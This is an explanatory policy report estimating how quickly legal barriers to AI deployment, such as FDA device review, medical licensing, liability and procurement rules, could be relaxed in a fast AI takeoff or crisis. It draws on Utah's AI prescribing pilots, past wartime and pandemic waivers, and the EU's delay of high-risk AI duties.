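# How long legal barriers to AI deployment would last in a fast takeoff or an AI race

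## Which laws stand between a capable AI and its use

Legal barriers to AI deployment are rules that forbid an AI system from doing a task, or allow it only if an agency has approved the product, a licensed person does or checks the work, someone is liable for any damage, or an official has signed off. Most of these rules are older than AI. Legislatures and courts made them for drugs, doctors, lorries and defence contractors, and the rules now apply to software because it has begun to do some of the same work.

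A forecast of AI's effects based only on what AI systems can do will date those effects too early, by however long these laws keep the systems out of use. In ordinary times that can be years. It is much less clear how long the laws would hold if AI improved very fast, or if a slump, a war or a close race with a rival state made a government want AI in use immediately. The *legal lag* is the time from such an event until the use is lawful in practice. It has several steps, some of which officials can skip.

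### Takeoff and the capability-impact gap

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It counts as fast if it lasts months to a few years. In the usual account, AI systems take over part of the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Experts disagree about whether this will happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, cites a 2025 pilot survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress (2018 to 2024) would soon fit into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. That threefold speed-up would be milder than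 most stories of fast takeoff, and AI has advanced since the survey.

The *capability-impact gap* is the time between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it widely in the economy or the state. Law is only one of its causes. A hospital that could lawfully install an excellent diagnostic program tomorrow would still have to pay for it, connect it to patient records, retrain staff and persuade doctors to rely on it. Software development gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes when there are few legal barriers, since nobody needs a licence to write code. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants took one to four years from release to widespread use among developers. Adoption is harder for small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, because many lack the expertise, computing infrastructure and money for integration.

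Unreliability also causes delay. In the usual measurements, an AI system counts as able to do a task if it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but many professions would probably need more than 80% before they let it work alone. Some of the delay that appears to be legal is therefore time spent waiting for a product that works well enough. The causes of delay also reinforce one another. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* describes how opaque systems make practitioners sceptical, which then slows regulatory approval.

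How much time a government saves by waiving an approval requirement depends on whether other delays come after the approval or run alongside it. If a hospital waits for approval before it starts integrating an AI product, a waiver saves the full length of the approval process. If the hospital prepares during the agency's review, a waiver saves less, and it saves nothing if the preparation takes as long as the review or longer.

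### Four kinds of rule

The most visible of these laws require approval before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a medical device, and software that diagnoses disease can count as a device. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the three main routes. A 510(k) submission must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market (a predicate). The De Novo route is for products of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route.

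First Read, a generative AI tool from Aidoc that analyses a chest X-ray and writes a preliminary report for a radiologist to review, is now going through this system. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Aidoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had given the tool its Breakthrough designation. The designation eases development and review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool. The rules for vehicles vary more by country. In the European Union, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the approval that delays a driverless taxi is often a permit from a state such as California.

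Licensing laws apply to people rather than products. Suppose an AI system could take a patient's history, diagnose an infection and choose the right antibiotic. Even if regulators cleared it as a medical device, it could not legally prescribe the drug, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Much the same is true of giving legal advice to a client. A licensed doctor or lawyer may use the AI, so in practice these laws often amount to requiring a human signature.

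Liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong, but it doesn't forbid any use of AI in advance. A firm that expects to pay may decide not to use AI for a task, or may have an employee supervise it. Air Canada needed no one's approval to put a chatbot on its website, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

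Finally, governments have rules for what they buy and run. If an intelligence agency wants a language model to summarize secret reports, it has to follow procurement law to buy it, an official has to authorize the system to operate on the classified network, and the staff who maintain it there need security clearances. A private firm could start using the same model on the day it decides to.

Who can change a rule differs from one kind to the next. For the United States the division is roughly this:

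| Kind of rule | Agency | National legislature | State | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Clears products, writes guidance, grants exemptions | Can rewrite the standard of evidence or exempt a class of products | Issues permits for driverless cars; has little say over medical devices | Can annul an agency's decision |
| Licensing of persons | State boards interpret and enforce the licence | Could override state law but has mostly left it alone | Defines who may practise | The state's highest court usually regulates lawyers |
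| Liability | Little direct power | Can cap or bar claims | Can cap or bar claims | Makes much of the law, case by case |
| Procurement and security clearance | Writes most of the detail and grants waivers | Sets the framework and the budget | Controls only its own purchases | Hears challenges from losing bidders |

Of the four kinds of law, procurement is the only one that a national executive controls almost by itself, and licensing is the one it has least control over. Congress could override the states' licensing laws, which is called preemption, but that would normally take a statute. One product can run into all four kinds. A federal veterans' hospital that wanted First Read to issue reports with no radiologist would need to get FDA clearance for that use, find a way round the radiologist's licence, settle who pays for a missed tumour, and sign a procurement contract.

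### How much of the healthcare lag is law

Bengio and colleagues write that healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need "three to five additional years" for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before they spread widely. They cite a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Goldfarb and Teodoridis, *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, which predates the current generation of AI systems. The estimate does not separate how much time each of the three steps adds.

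The time the FDA takes to decide is one part of the legal share that has been measured well. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses the agency's public summaries to calculate the days from submission to clearance for 168 devices from 2024. The median was 162 days, with a range from 23 to 887. It was 151 days for 510(k) submissions and 372 for De Novo. The FDA's list has grown since, and Alshahrani counts 235 authorizations for 2024, so these medians cover about seven in ten of that year's devices. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 devices from 1995 to 2024, gives medians of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval, the last from only four devices.

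A 162-day review takes up 9% to 15% of a healthcare lag of three to five years, and a 372-day De Novo review takes up 20% to 34%. The agency's own review time therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the lag, and for most products it is nearer a tenth.

Law's total share is at least this large. A manufacturer has to gather evidence before it submits anything, some of it only because the FDA requires it. After clearance, privacy law still restricts what a hospital may do with patient data. The medians also leave out every product whose maker gave up or never applied. These effects are harder to measure than days in a queue, and some would occur without any regulator, since a careful hospital would want to see a trial anyway.

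A more serious problem is that these medians come from FDA reviews of familiar products, so they may not apply to a very capable AI. Almarie and colleagues could identify a predicate for 97.5% of the 510(k) devices, and the typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. A general AI doctor would have no such predicate. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), a commentator's survey of the agency's list, reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI or a large language model.

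The FDA has not yet decided how to evaluate generative AI medical devices. It requested public comment in a discussion paper on 18 August (FDA, 2026) and had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The paper describes an approach in which scrutiny would rise with a device's clinical significance and autonomy, and a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in the clinic (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). But it sets no current expectations. The director of the FDA's digital health centre told STAT that formal guidance is the goal, according to Mondaq, but the agency has not yet issued any.

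For a product of this sort, the legal lag includes the time the agency needs to decide what evidence it wants, which the median review times don't measure. Once the agency has authorized the first product, later ones may go faster. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the list created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices by 510(k).

Other sectors have no comparable breakdown. Experts cited by Bengio and colleagues expect autonomous vehicle deployment to still be limited in 2030, because of cultural resistance and infrastructure as well as regulatory pushback. Researchers disagree about whether gaps like these will close quickly. Some point to the rapid uptake of AI tools in particular sectors and expect deployment to accelerate wherever organisations see clear productivity gains or a competitor pulling ahead. Others hold that organisations and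 regulators inherently take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do. The FDA figures only partly support this second view, since a five-month review does not explain a lag of years. Neither side's evidence comes from a case in which a government badly wanted to remove the barrier.

### Why weeks and years differ in kind

Whether a legal lag is long depends on how fast AI improves. The common yardstick is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon at 80% success had doubled about every seven months over six years. Estimates from 2026 show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for the horizon at 50% success, though in March METR corrected its estimates and cut those for recent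 models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for the horizon at 80%, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The lags discussed so far, with six weeks added as an example of a quick waiver, come out as follows:

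| Legal lag | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 162 days (median FDA review, 2024) | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 372 days (median De Novo review, 2024) | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| Three years | 512 times | 35 times |
| Five years | about 33,000 times | 380 times |

The bottom rows are too uncertain to serve as forecasts. The tasks behind the trend come mostly from software work and leave out much of the mess of real projects, and METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But the contrast between the top and bottom rows holds even if the trend is off by a good deal. A system that becomes lawful after six weeks is still close to the best in existence, while one that becomes lawful after three years is far out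 of date unless its maker may update it in the meantime. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes through a predetermined change control plan, but only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues examined had one.

A lag of years could also outlast a fast takeoff. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in two years, but could not be used in hospitals, in courts or on roads until after three, the takeoff would be over before it reached those parts of the economy. AI research could continue in the meantime, because a company generally needs no device clearance, professional licence or government contract to use its own models to write code and run experiments.

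## The steps by which a rule is relaxed, and how long each takes

How long a rule holds under pressure depends on what officials have to do between the event and the lawful use. The legal lag *L* is the sum of five delays:

*L* = *R* + *D* + *P* + *C* + *U*

*R* is the time officials take to recognise the crisis, *D* the time to reach a political decision, *P* the time to prepare the legal instrument, *C* any delay in court, and *U* the time people take to act once the rule is relaxed. The lag is shorter than their sum if steps overlap, for example if lawyers draft a waiver while ministers are still arguing.

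Recognition takes hours when a war starts but can take years when a trend is gradual. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, gives two examples of experts misjudging exponential growth. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while it grew by roughly 25% a year. A ministry could misjudge a fast takeoff in the same way. There may be no day on which everyone agrees that the takeoff has begun, and so no clear date from which to measure the delay.

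The political decision takes longer when more people can block it. Utah's AI office can suspend a state rule for a company only if the head of the relevant agency agrees, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's Medical Licensing Board has no such veto. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state in a letter to suspend a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day, and pointed out that the board is advisory. If the board's consent had been necessary, the pilot might never have started.

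Preparation is short if the legal power exists and someone has already drafted the text. Courts add no delay unless somebody sues and a judge suspends the change, so the expected court delay is the length of a suspension multiplied by its probability. The threat of a suit can also lengthen preparation, because the agency's lawyers will want a fuller justification.

Uptake can be slow even after the announcement. Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026, but KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported in July that human doctors were still reviewing every renewal, as the agreement requires in its first phase. To avoid double counting, *U* should include only delays caused by the terms of the permission or by doubt about whether it will last, not the time needed for technical integration.

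### Five instruments, from fastest to slowest

*P* depends largely on which legal instrument officials use. The last column below is a rough judgement of how quickly each can be used when officials are in a hurry.

| Instrument | Authority it needs | Example | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement discretion | The agency's ordinary control over which breaches it pursues | The FDA's TEMPO pilot, 2026 | Days |
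| Waiver | A statute that already lets officials suspend the rule | Utah's agreement with Doctronic, 2026 | Days to months |
| Emergency rule without notice and comment | Power to make rules on the subject, and good cause to skip consultation | Medicare's interim pandemic rule, 2020 | Weeks |
| Executive order | The president's authority over federal agencies | The order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Days to sign, often months to carry out |
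| New statute | A vote of the legislature and, usually, the executive's signature | Utah's SB 149, 2024 | Days in rare cases, usually months or years |

With enforcement discretion, an agency keeps a rule but chooses not to enforce it. Under the TEMPO pilot, makers of digital health devices can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, in return for collecting data on how the devices perform (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA Announces Pilot to Promote Access to Digital Health Devices*). An agency could write such a notice in days, but the FDA had no reason to hurry. It was to start accepting statements of interest on 2 January 2026, with room for about 10 manufacturers per clinical area (ArentFox Schiff, *Staying on TEMPO*). ACCESS, the Medicare payment model in which clinicians would use the devices, was scheduled to launch on 5 July (McDermott,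 *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*). A later administration can withdraw such permission as easily as the FDA gave it.

A waiver suspends the rule for named cases, though in practice it can be hard to distinguish from a promise not to enforce the rule. Utah officials describe SB 149 as a power to waive requirements temporarily. But *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of three further agreements announced in October 2026, points out that the state agreed only not to enforce specified provisions. The companies are still subject to federal law, and patients can still sue them.

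An emergency rule changes the legal text for everyone it covers. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets them skip both steps for good cause. Medicare's administrators did so in spring 2020 with an interim final rule that let doctors supervise some staff by video instead of in person. Opponents can challenge the claim of good cause in court, which may add some of the time saved in *P* to *C*.

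A president can sign an executive order in a day, but the order mostly instructs other officials, who then need a separate legal instrument to act. The order of December 2025 called Colorado's AI law onerous, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed and re-enacted its framework in the second quarter of 2026. The state legislature had to make that change, and the governor had wanted a revision since he signed the original law, so the order may not have been the main cause. The order didn't stop other states from legislating. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts over 240 bills on AI in health care from 43 states in the first months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025.

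Congress can pass a statute within days, as it did in March 2020, but that is unusual. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A state legislature may not be in session. The American College of Surgeons (2026) noted in late March that four states, including Texas, had no session that year and ten others had already adjourned. A governor can call a special session, but legislators still have to vote for the change.

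### Power delegated before the crisis

Passing the statute before anyone needs it saves the most time. Utah's legislature adjourned on 6 March 2026, but the state could still approve three new medical pilots in October because SB 149 had already delegated the power. Texas had no legislative session in 2026, but it is also waiving rules for AI companies. It is doing so under a sandbox (a scheme for supervised trials outside the normal rules), which the law firm Hooper Lundy notes the state had already created.

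Utah's office needed time to start using its power. The legislature created the office in May 2024, and it signed its first agreement on 2 December, with the maker of a mental-wellness app for teenagers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Doctronic's pilot began 13 months later. A government that set up such an office during a crisis would presumably move faster, but it would still have to hire people, write procedures and find applicants. The think tank Chatham House finds that crises tend to activate existing governance mechanisms rather than trigger new ones.

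Winter and Bullock's proposals are about building the capacity to regulate AI, but much of the same capacity would help a government to relax rules. They argue that building it takes years, and that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on it now. Several of their proposals would shorten particular terms of the sum:

- If developers had to report on their frontier models and government bodies tested them, officials would learn sooner what the models can do, which shortens *R*.
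- A "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency would shorten *P*.
- Agencies can update technical definitions faster than legislatures can amend statutes, which also shortens *P*. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill.

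They also favour if-then rules, which take effect when a stated condition is met. A legislature could use one to loosen a law, settling the political argument before the crisis begins. For example, it could allow an AI to renew prescriptions once the AI has agreed with physicians in 95% of test cases.

Winter and Bullock think governments could abuse emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, so they do not propose expanding these powers greatly. They also accept that skipping notice and comment shuts out the public, and that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much Congress can delegate. The newsletter Import AI says that a sufficiently motivated government can use a legal authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. If so, delays in a real emergency could be shorter than existing statutes suggest, though an agency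 that stretches its powers is also more likely to lose in court.

### The slowest rule and the fastest route

Most uses of AI run into more than one rule. If all of the rules must yield, and officials work on them at the same time, the lag is the longest of the separate lags:

*L* = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

If three rules block a use and would take 10 days, 60 days and two years to relax, the use stays blocked for two years, even if the government abolishes the first two rules overnight. But if there are several legal routes to the same use and any one of them is enough, the lag is the shortest of their lags, min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ).

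The probability of deployment also depends on whether every rule must be relaxed or one open route is enough. Suppose each of five rules has an 80% chance of being relaxed within three months. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are relaxed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If there are instead five alternative routes, each with a 20% chance of opening in that time, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In a real crisis the outcomes would be correlated, because the same pressure acts on every rule. The chance that all five rules are relaxed would then be higher than 33%, and the chance that at least one route opens would be lower than 67%.

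The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill, combines the two structures. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it *and* the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. For the FDA's part any of several routes would do. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the 510(k) route, the section of the law that contains De Novo, premarket approval, and emergency use authorization, which is temporary permission for an unapproved product in a declared emergency. The lag after enactment would therefore be

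*L* = max(state, min(510(k), De Novo, premarket approval, emergency authorization))

If the state needs 30 days and the AI has no predicate, the lag is the length of the De Novo review, which had a median of 372 days in 2024. A faster state would not shorten it. An emergency authorization that took 60 days would cut the lag to 60 days. But Congress would have to pass the bill first, and in mid-2026, a year and a half after its introduction, it was still in committee.

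### An AI that prescribes medicine

Within narrow limits, AI systems in Utah already prescribe. Doctronic's chatbot handles renewals for chronic conditions, and on 5 October 2026 Nolla Health's app began issuing first prescriptions for eight topical acne medicines, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports. An AI that could prescribe any drug to anyone in the United States would face all of these rules:

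| Rule | Could it yield in days? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal device law | Yes | The FDA can announce that it will not enforce it |
| Federal prescription requirement | Probably not | Recognising an AI as a practitioner would probably take Congress |
| State medical practice law | Only where officials have a waiver power | Other states need a statute |
| Controlled-substance law | Not for an AI acting alone | Prescribers need a federal registration meant for licensed practitioners |
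| Malpractice liability | No, but it doesn't have to | It forbids nothing in advance |
| Insurers' payment rules | Mostly not, but they don't have to | Patients can pay for themselves |

Medical device law is already being quietly relaxed. KSL reports that the FDA has signalled a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, and therefore a matter for the states. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

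Utah cannot waive the federal prescription requirement, but its pilots come closer to meeting it by keeping a human prescriber's name on the paperwork. According to Holland & Knight, each Nolla prescription is marked as AI-initiated and carries the overseeing prescriber's identification number. It is unclear whether this is enough. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the questions of whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly includes it, and whether pharmacies in other states may accept these prescriptions.

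Most of the legislative activity is in state practice law. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a pro-AI think tank, would license an AI as a type of healthcare provider instead of regulating it as a device. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee such providers. An Idaho bill would also require a surety bond of at least $50,000, liability insurance and background checks, according to the Idaho Freedom Foundation. In ordinary politics these bills are unlikely to pass, since some states won't let even trained humans practice without supervision. The American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports that five states, including Idaho, defeated bills this year to free physician assistants from supervision.

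In a health emergency, the federal government may be able to relax a rule faster by overriding state law. In August 2020 the health secretary used the PREP Act of 2005 to let pharmacists give childhood vaccines even where state law did not allow it. Nobody has tested whether that power could cover software, and it would be little use in a recession or an arms race.

Rules on controlled drugs, such as opioids, are harder to relax. In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration let doctors prescribe these drugs without first seeing the patient in person, under an exception that Congress had written in 2008. That changed how a registered human could prescribe, but letting an AI hold the registration would probably take a new statute. Utah's prescribing pilots all exclude controlled drugs.

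Payment rules change once a year. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a new category for software-based services, such as reading electrocardiograms, and would move 21 billing codes into it in 2027. Utah's patients don't have to wait for this, because they can pay for AI services themselves. A Doctronic renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

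The lag therefore depends largely on how much of the job the AI takes over. For AI to prescribe opioids nationwide without a clinician, the slowest rules to change would be those controlled by Congress and the most reluctant state, and the lag could be years. For routine drugs prescribed under a clinician's name and paid for by the patient, in a state with a waiver power, a determined government could probably allow AI prescribing in days or weeks. The main delay would then be the supervised phases. A physician checks Nolla's prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, and the company has to reach 95% agreement to move on. Because these phases depend on patient numbers, heavy demand would shorten them, as long as the reviewers and Utah's AI office kept up.

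After that, a physician has to check only one prescription in ten. If each check takes as long as before, the same physician can cover ten times as many prescriptions, without any change to the federal definition of a practitioner.

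## How long relaxation took in past crises and under slow rivalry

Governments have relaxed some rules within a day of a shock and failed to relax others after trying for well over a year. The table below gives eleven cases. For a war, a bank failure or an epidemic, the count runs from the event, or from the first official declaration of an emergency, to the day the change took effect. The two AI cases at the bottom had no single triggering event, so their count starts with a formal proposal or a first vote and leaves out the time when pressure was building.

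| Trigger | Date | Rule relaxed | Instrument | Days elapsed | Lapsed or stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor | 7 December 1941 | Competitive bidding for US military contracts | New statute, then an executive order | 11 to the statute, 20 to the order | Temporary, for the war and six months after |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Limits on central bank loans to non-banks | Emergency lending power from 1932 | 1 | Stayed, but Congress narrowed the power in 2010 |
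| Failure of Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | The US Treasury's lack of power to buy banks' bad assets | New statute | 18 | Lapsed in 2010 |
| US public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | Medicare's limits on telehealth | New statute, then a waiver | 46 | Stayed, through repeated temporary extensions |
| US public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | Privacy penalties for video consultations | Enforcement discretion | 46 | Lapsed in 2023 |
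| New York state emergency | 7 March 2020 | State licence for doctors from other states | Governor's order | 11 | Lapsed in 2021 |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Ukraine's tendering rules for defence purchases | Cabinet resolution | 4 | Replaced in late 2022 |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Ukraine's terms for buying domestic drones | Cabinet resolution | About 390 | Began as a trial scheme |
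| Russian invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | German environmental assessment of floating gas terminals | New statute | 97 | Stayed, and widened in 2023 |
| European Commission's proposal | 19 November 2025 | Start date of the EU's duties for high-risk AI | New EU regulation | 250 | New dates are December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US House vote for a moratorium | 22 May 2025 | State AI laws | None passed | 559 by 2 December 2026, still open | Not relaxed |

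### Wars, a bank failure and a pandemic

Before the Second World War, the US armed forces normally had to advertise for bids and accept the lowest responsible one. Congress received a bill to change this on 15 December 1941, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it three days later as the First War Powers Act. The Act let the president exempt departments from the contract laws, which he did by executive order. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) allowed the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission to skip competitive bidding from 27 December, 20 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Executive Order 9023* (Roosevelt, 1942) extended this to the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and several other civil agencies on 14 January, 38 days after the attack.

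The first order also kept some rules in place. Contractors still had to obey the laws on wages and hours, and could not discriminate by race. The government still could not sign contracts that paid a percentage of whatever the work cost. Where no other limit applied, the order capped fixed fees at 7% of the estimated cost. Even in a total war, the president removed the rules that slowed purchasing and kept most of the others.

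The Navy had needed some of this freedom earlier. In spring 1940 it began a huge expansion, and shipyards would not risk fixed-price bids for large ships. Congress let the Navy negotiate contracts for ships and aircraft from 28 June 1940, over 17 months before Pearl Harbor, according to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a chapter in a history of the Navy Department. For those purchases, there was therefore no legal lag after the attack. The chapter also distinguishes getting the authority from adapting the Navy's staff and peacetime procedures to it. That adaptation is part of uptake, the last term in the sum of delays.

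The 2008 financial crisis shows more clearly how much time an existing legal power can save, because the government responded to the same panic partly under an old law and partly under a new one. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, under a Depression-era power to lend outside the banking system in emergencies. The Treasury had no similar power to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, so it had to ask Congress. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell steeply that day. On 3 October the House passed an amended version, which President Bush signed within hours. The resulting Emergency Economic Stabilization Act is a loose guide to how fast Congress would lift a safety rule, because it mostly authorized spending, and legislatures usually find it easier to agree on money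 than on questions such as who may practise medicine.

Before the pandemic, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, normally paid for video consultations only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic. An act of 6 March 2020 let the health secretary waive those limits, and Medicare's administrators announced the waiver on 17 March. The same day, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services said it would not penalise doctors who used ordinary video apps in good faith. The department's notice *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery* (2020) lists FaceTime, Zoom and Skype among these apps.

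The civil rights office needed no new law and could have issued its notice on 31 January, when the secretary declared a public health emergency. It still took 46 days, as long as the waiver that required a new law. The delay therefore probably came from recognising the crisis and deciding to act. The law itself also delayed many other Medicare waivers. GAO's *COVID-19 Agencies Increased Use of Some Regulatory Flexibilities* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the secretary may waive these requirements only if there is both a public health emergency and a presidential emergency declaration. The president made his declaration on 13 March, 42 days after the secretary's.

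Governors already had the power to suspend state laws, including licensing laws, in a disaster. New York's governor declared an emergency on 7 March 2020, and on 18 March he let doctors with a licence from any US state practise in New York. Most other states issued similar waivers that spring. New York's ended with the state emergency in June 2021. (Vaccines and tests went through a separate system for authorizing unapproved products.)

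Four days after Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Ukraine's cabinet passed Resolution 169, which suspended ordinary tendering for defence purchases and let the state buy directly. This did not settle how the state should buy from the many small firms that began to make drones. In March 2023, about 13 months into the war, the cabinet introduced a trial scheme that simplified purchases of Ukrainian-made drones and allowed their makers a profit of up to 25%. It had the power to do this all along, so the delay probably came from working out which rules were holding production back. Similarly, a government at war might remove the obvious legal barriers to AI deployment in its first week but take a year to find the ones that matter most.

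After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Germany had to replace Russian gas. Three days later, Chancellor Scholz announced that the country would build two terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG). The LNG Acceleration Act, which took effect on 1 June, 97 days after the invasion, let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals and shortened the time for objections. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December, 296 days after the invasion. Builders had driven the first piles there in early May, before the Act took effect, so waiting for the Act delayed the gas by less than 97 days.

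### Relaxation without a shock

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Most of those duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. Negotiators for the member states and the Parliament expected to agree in late April but, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, they got stuck over AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They reached a provisional deal in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The Parliament adopted the text in June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was signed on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days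 after publication, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the duties would have started. The deadline probably explains at least part of the speed, since a deal in September would have left companies under the old rules for a while.

Rivalry may not have caused the delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen as saying that the EU was not backing down and only wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready first. The regulation's recitals give the same reason and add that member states were late in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But the case for the package was also about competitiveness. Raposo (2026),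 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the language of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" with Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on the European economy, which warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology. If the count starts with that report, the lag is 686 days instead of 250.

The Omnibus also did less than most of the crisis measures. It delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products. But it rolled back nothing already in force, as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, points out, so no AI system became lawful on 27 July that had been unlawful the day before. It also banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The EU delayed a barrier that was not yet in force, which is easier than removing an existing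 one because nobody yet relies on the protection. Even so, legislators cut back some of what the Commission wanted. The Commission had proposed to drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the final text keeps a weaker duty, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU merely bought time.

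In the United States, supporters of deregulation failed twice to override state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt to attach federal preemption to an unrelated bill also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that Republican leaders then planned to try again with a package on children's online safety.

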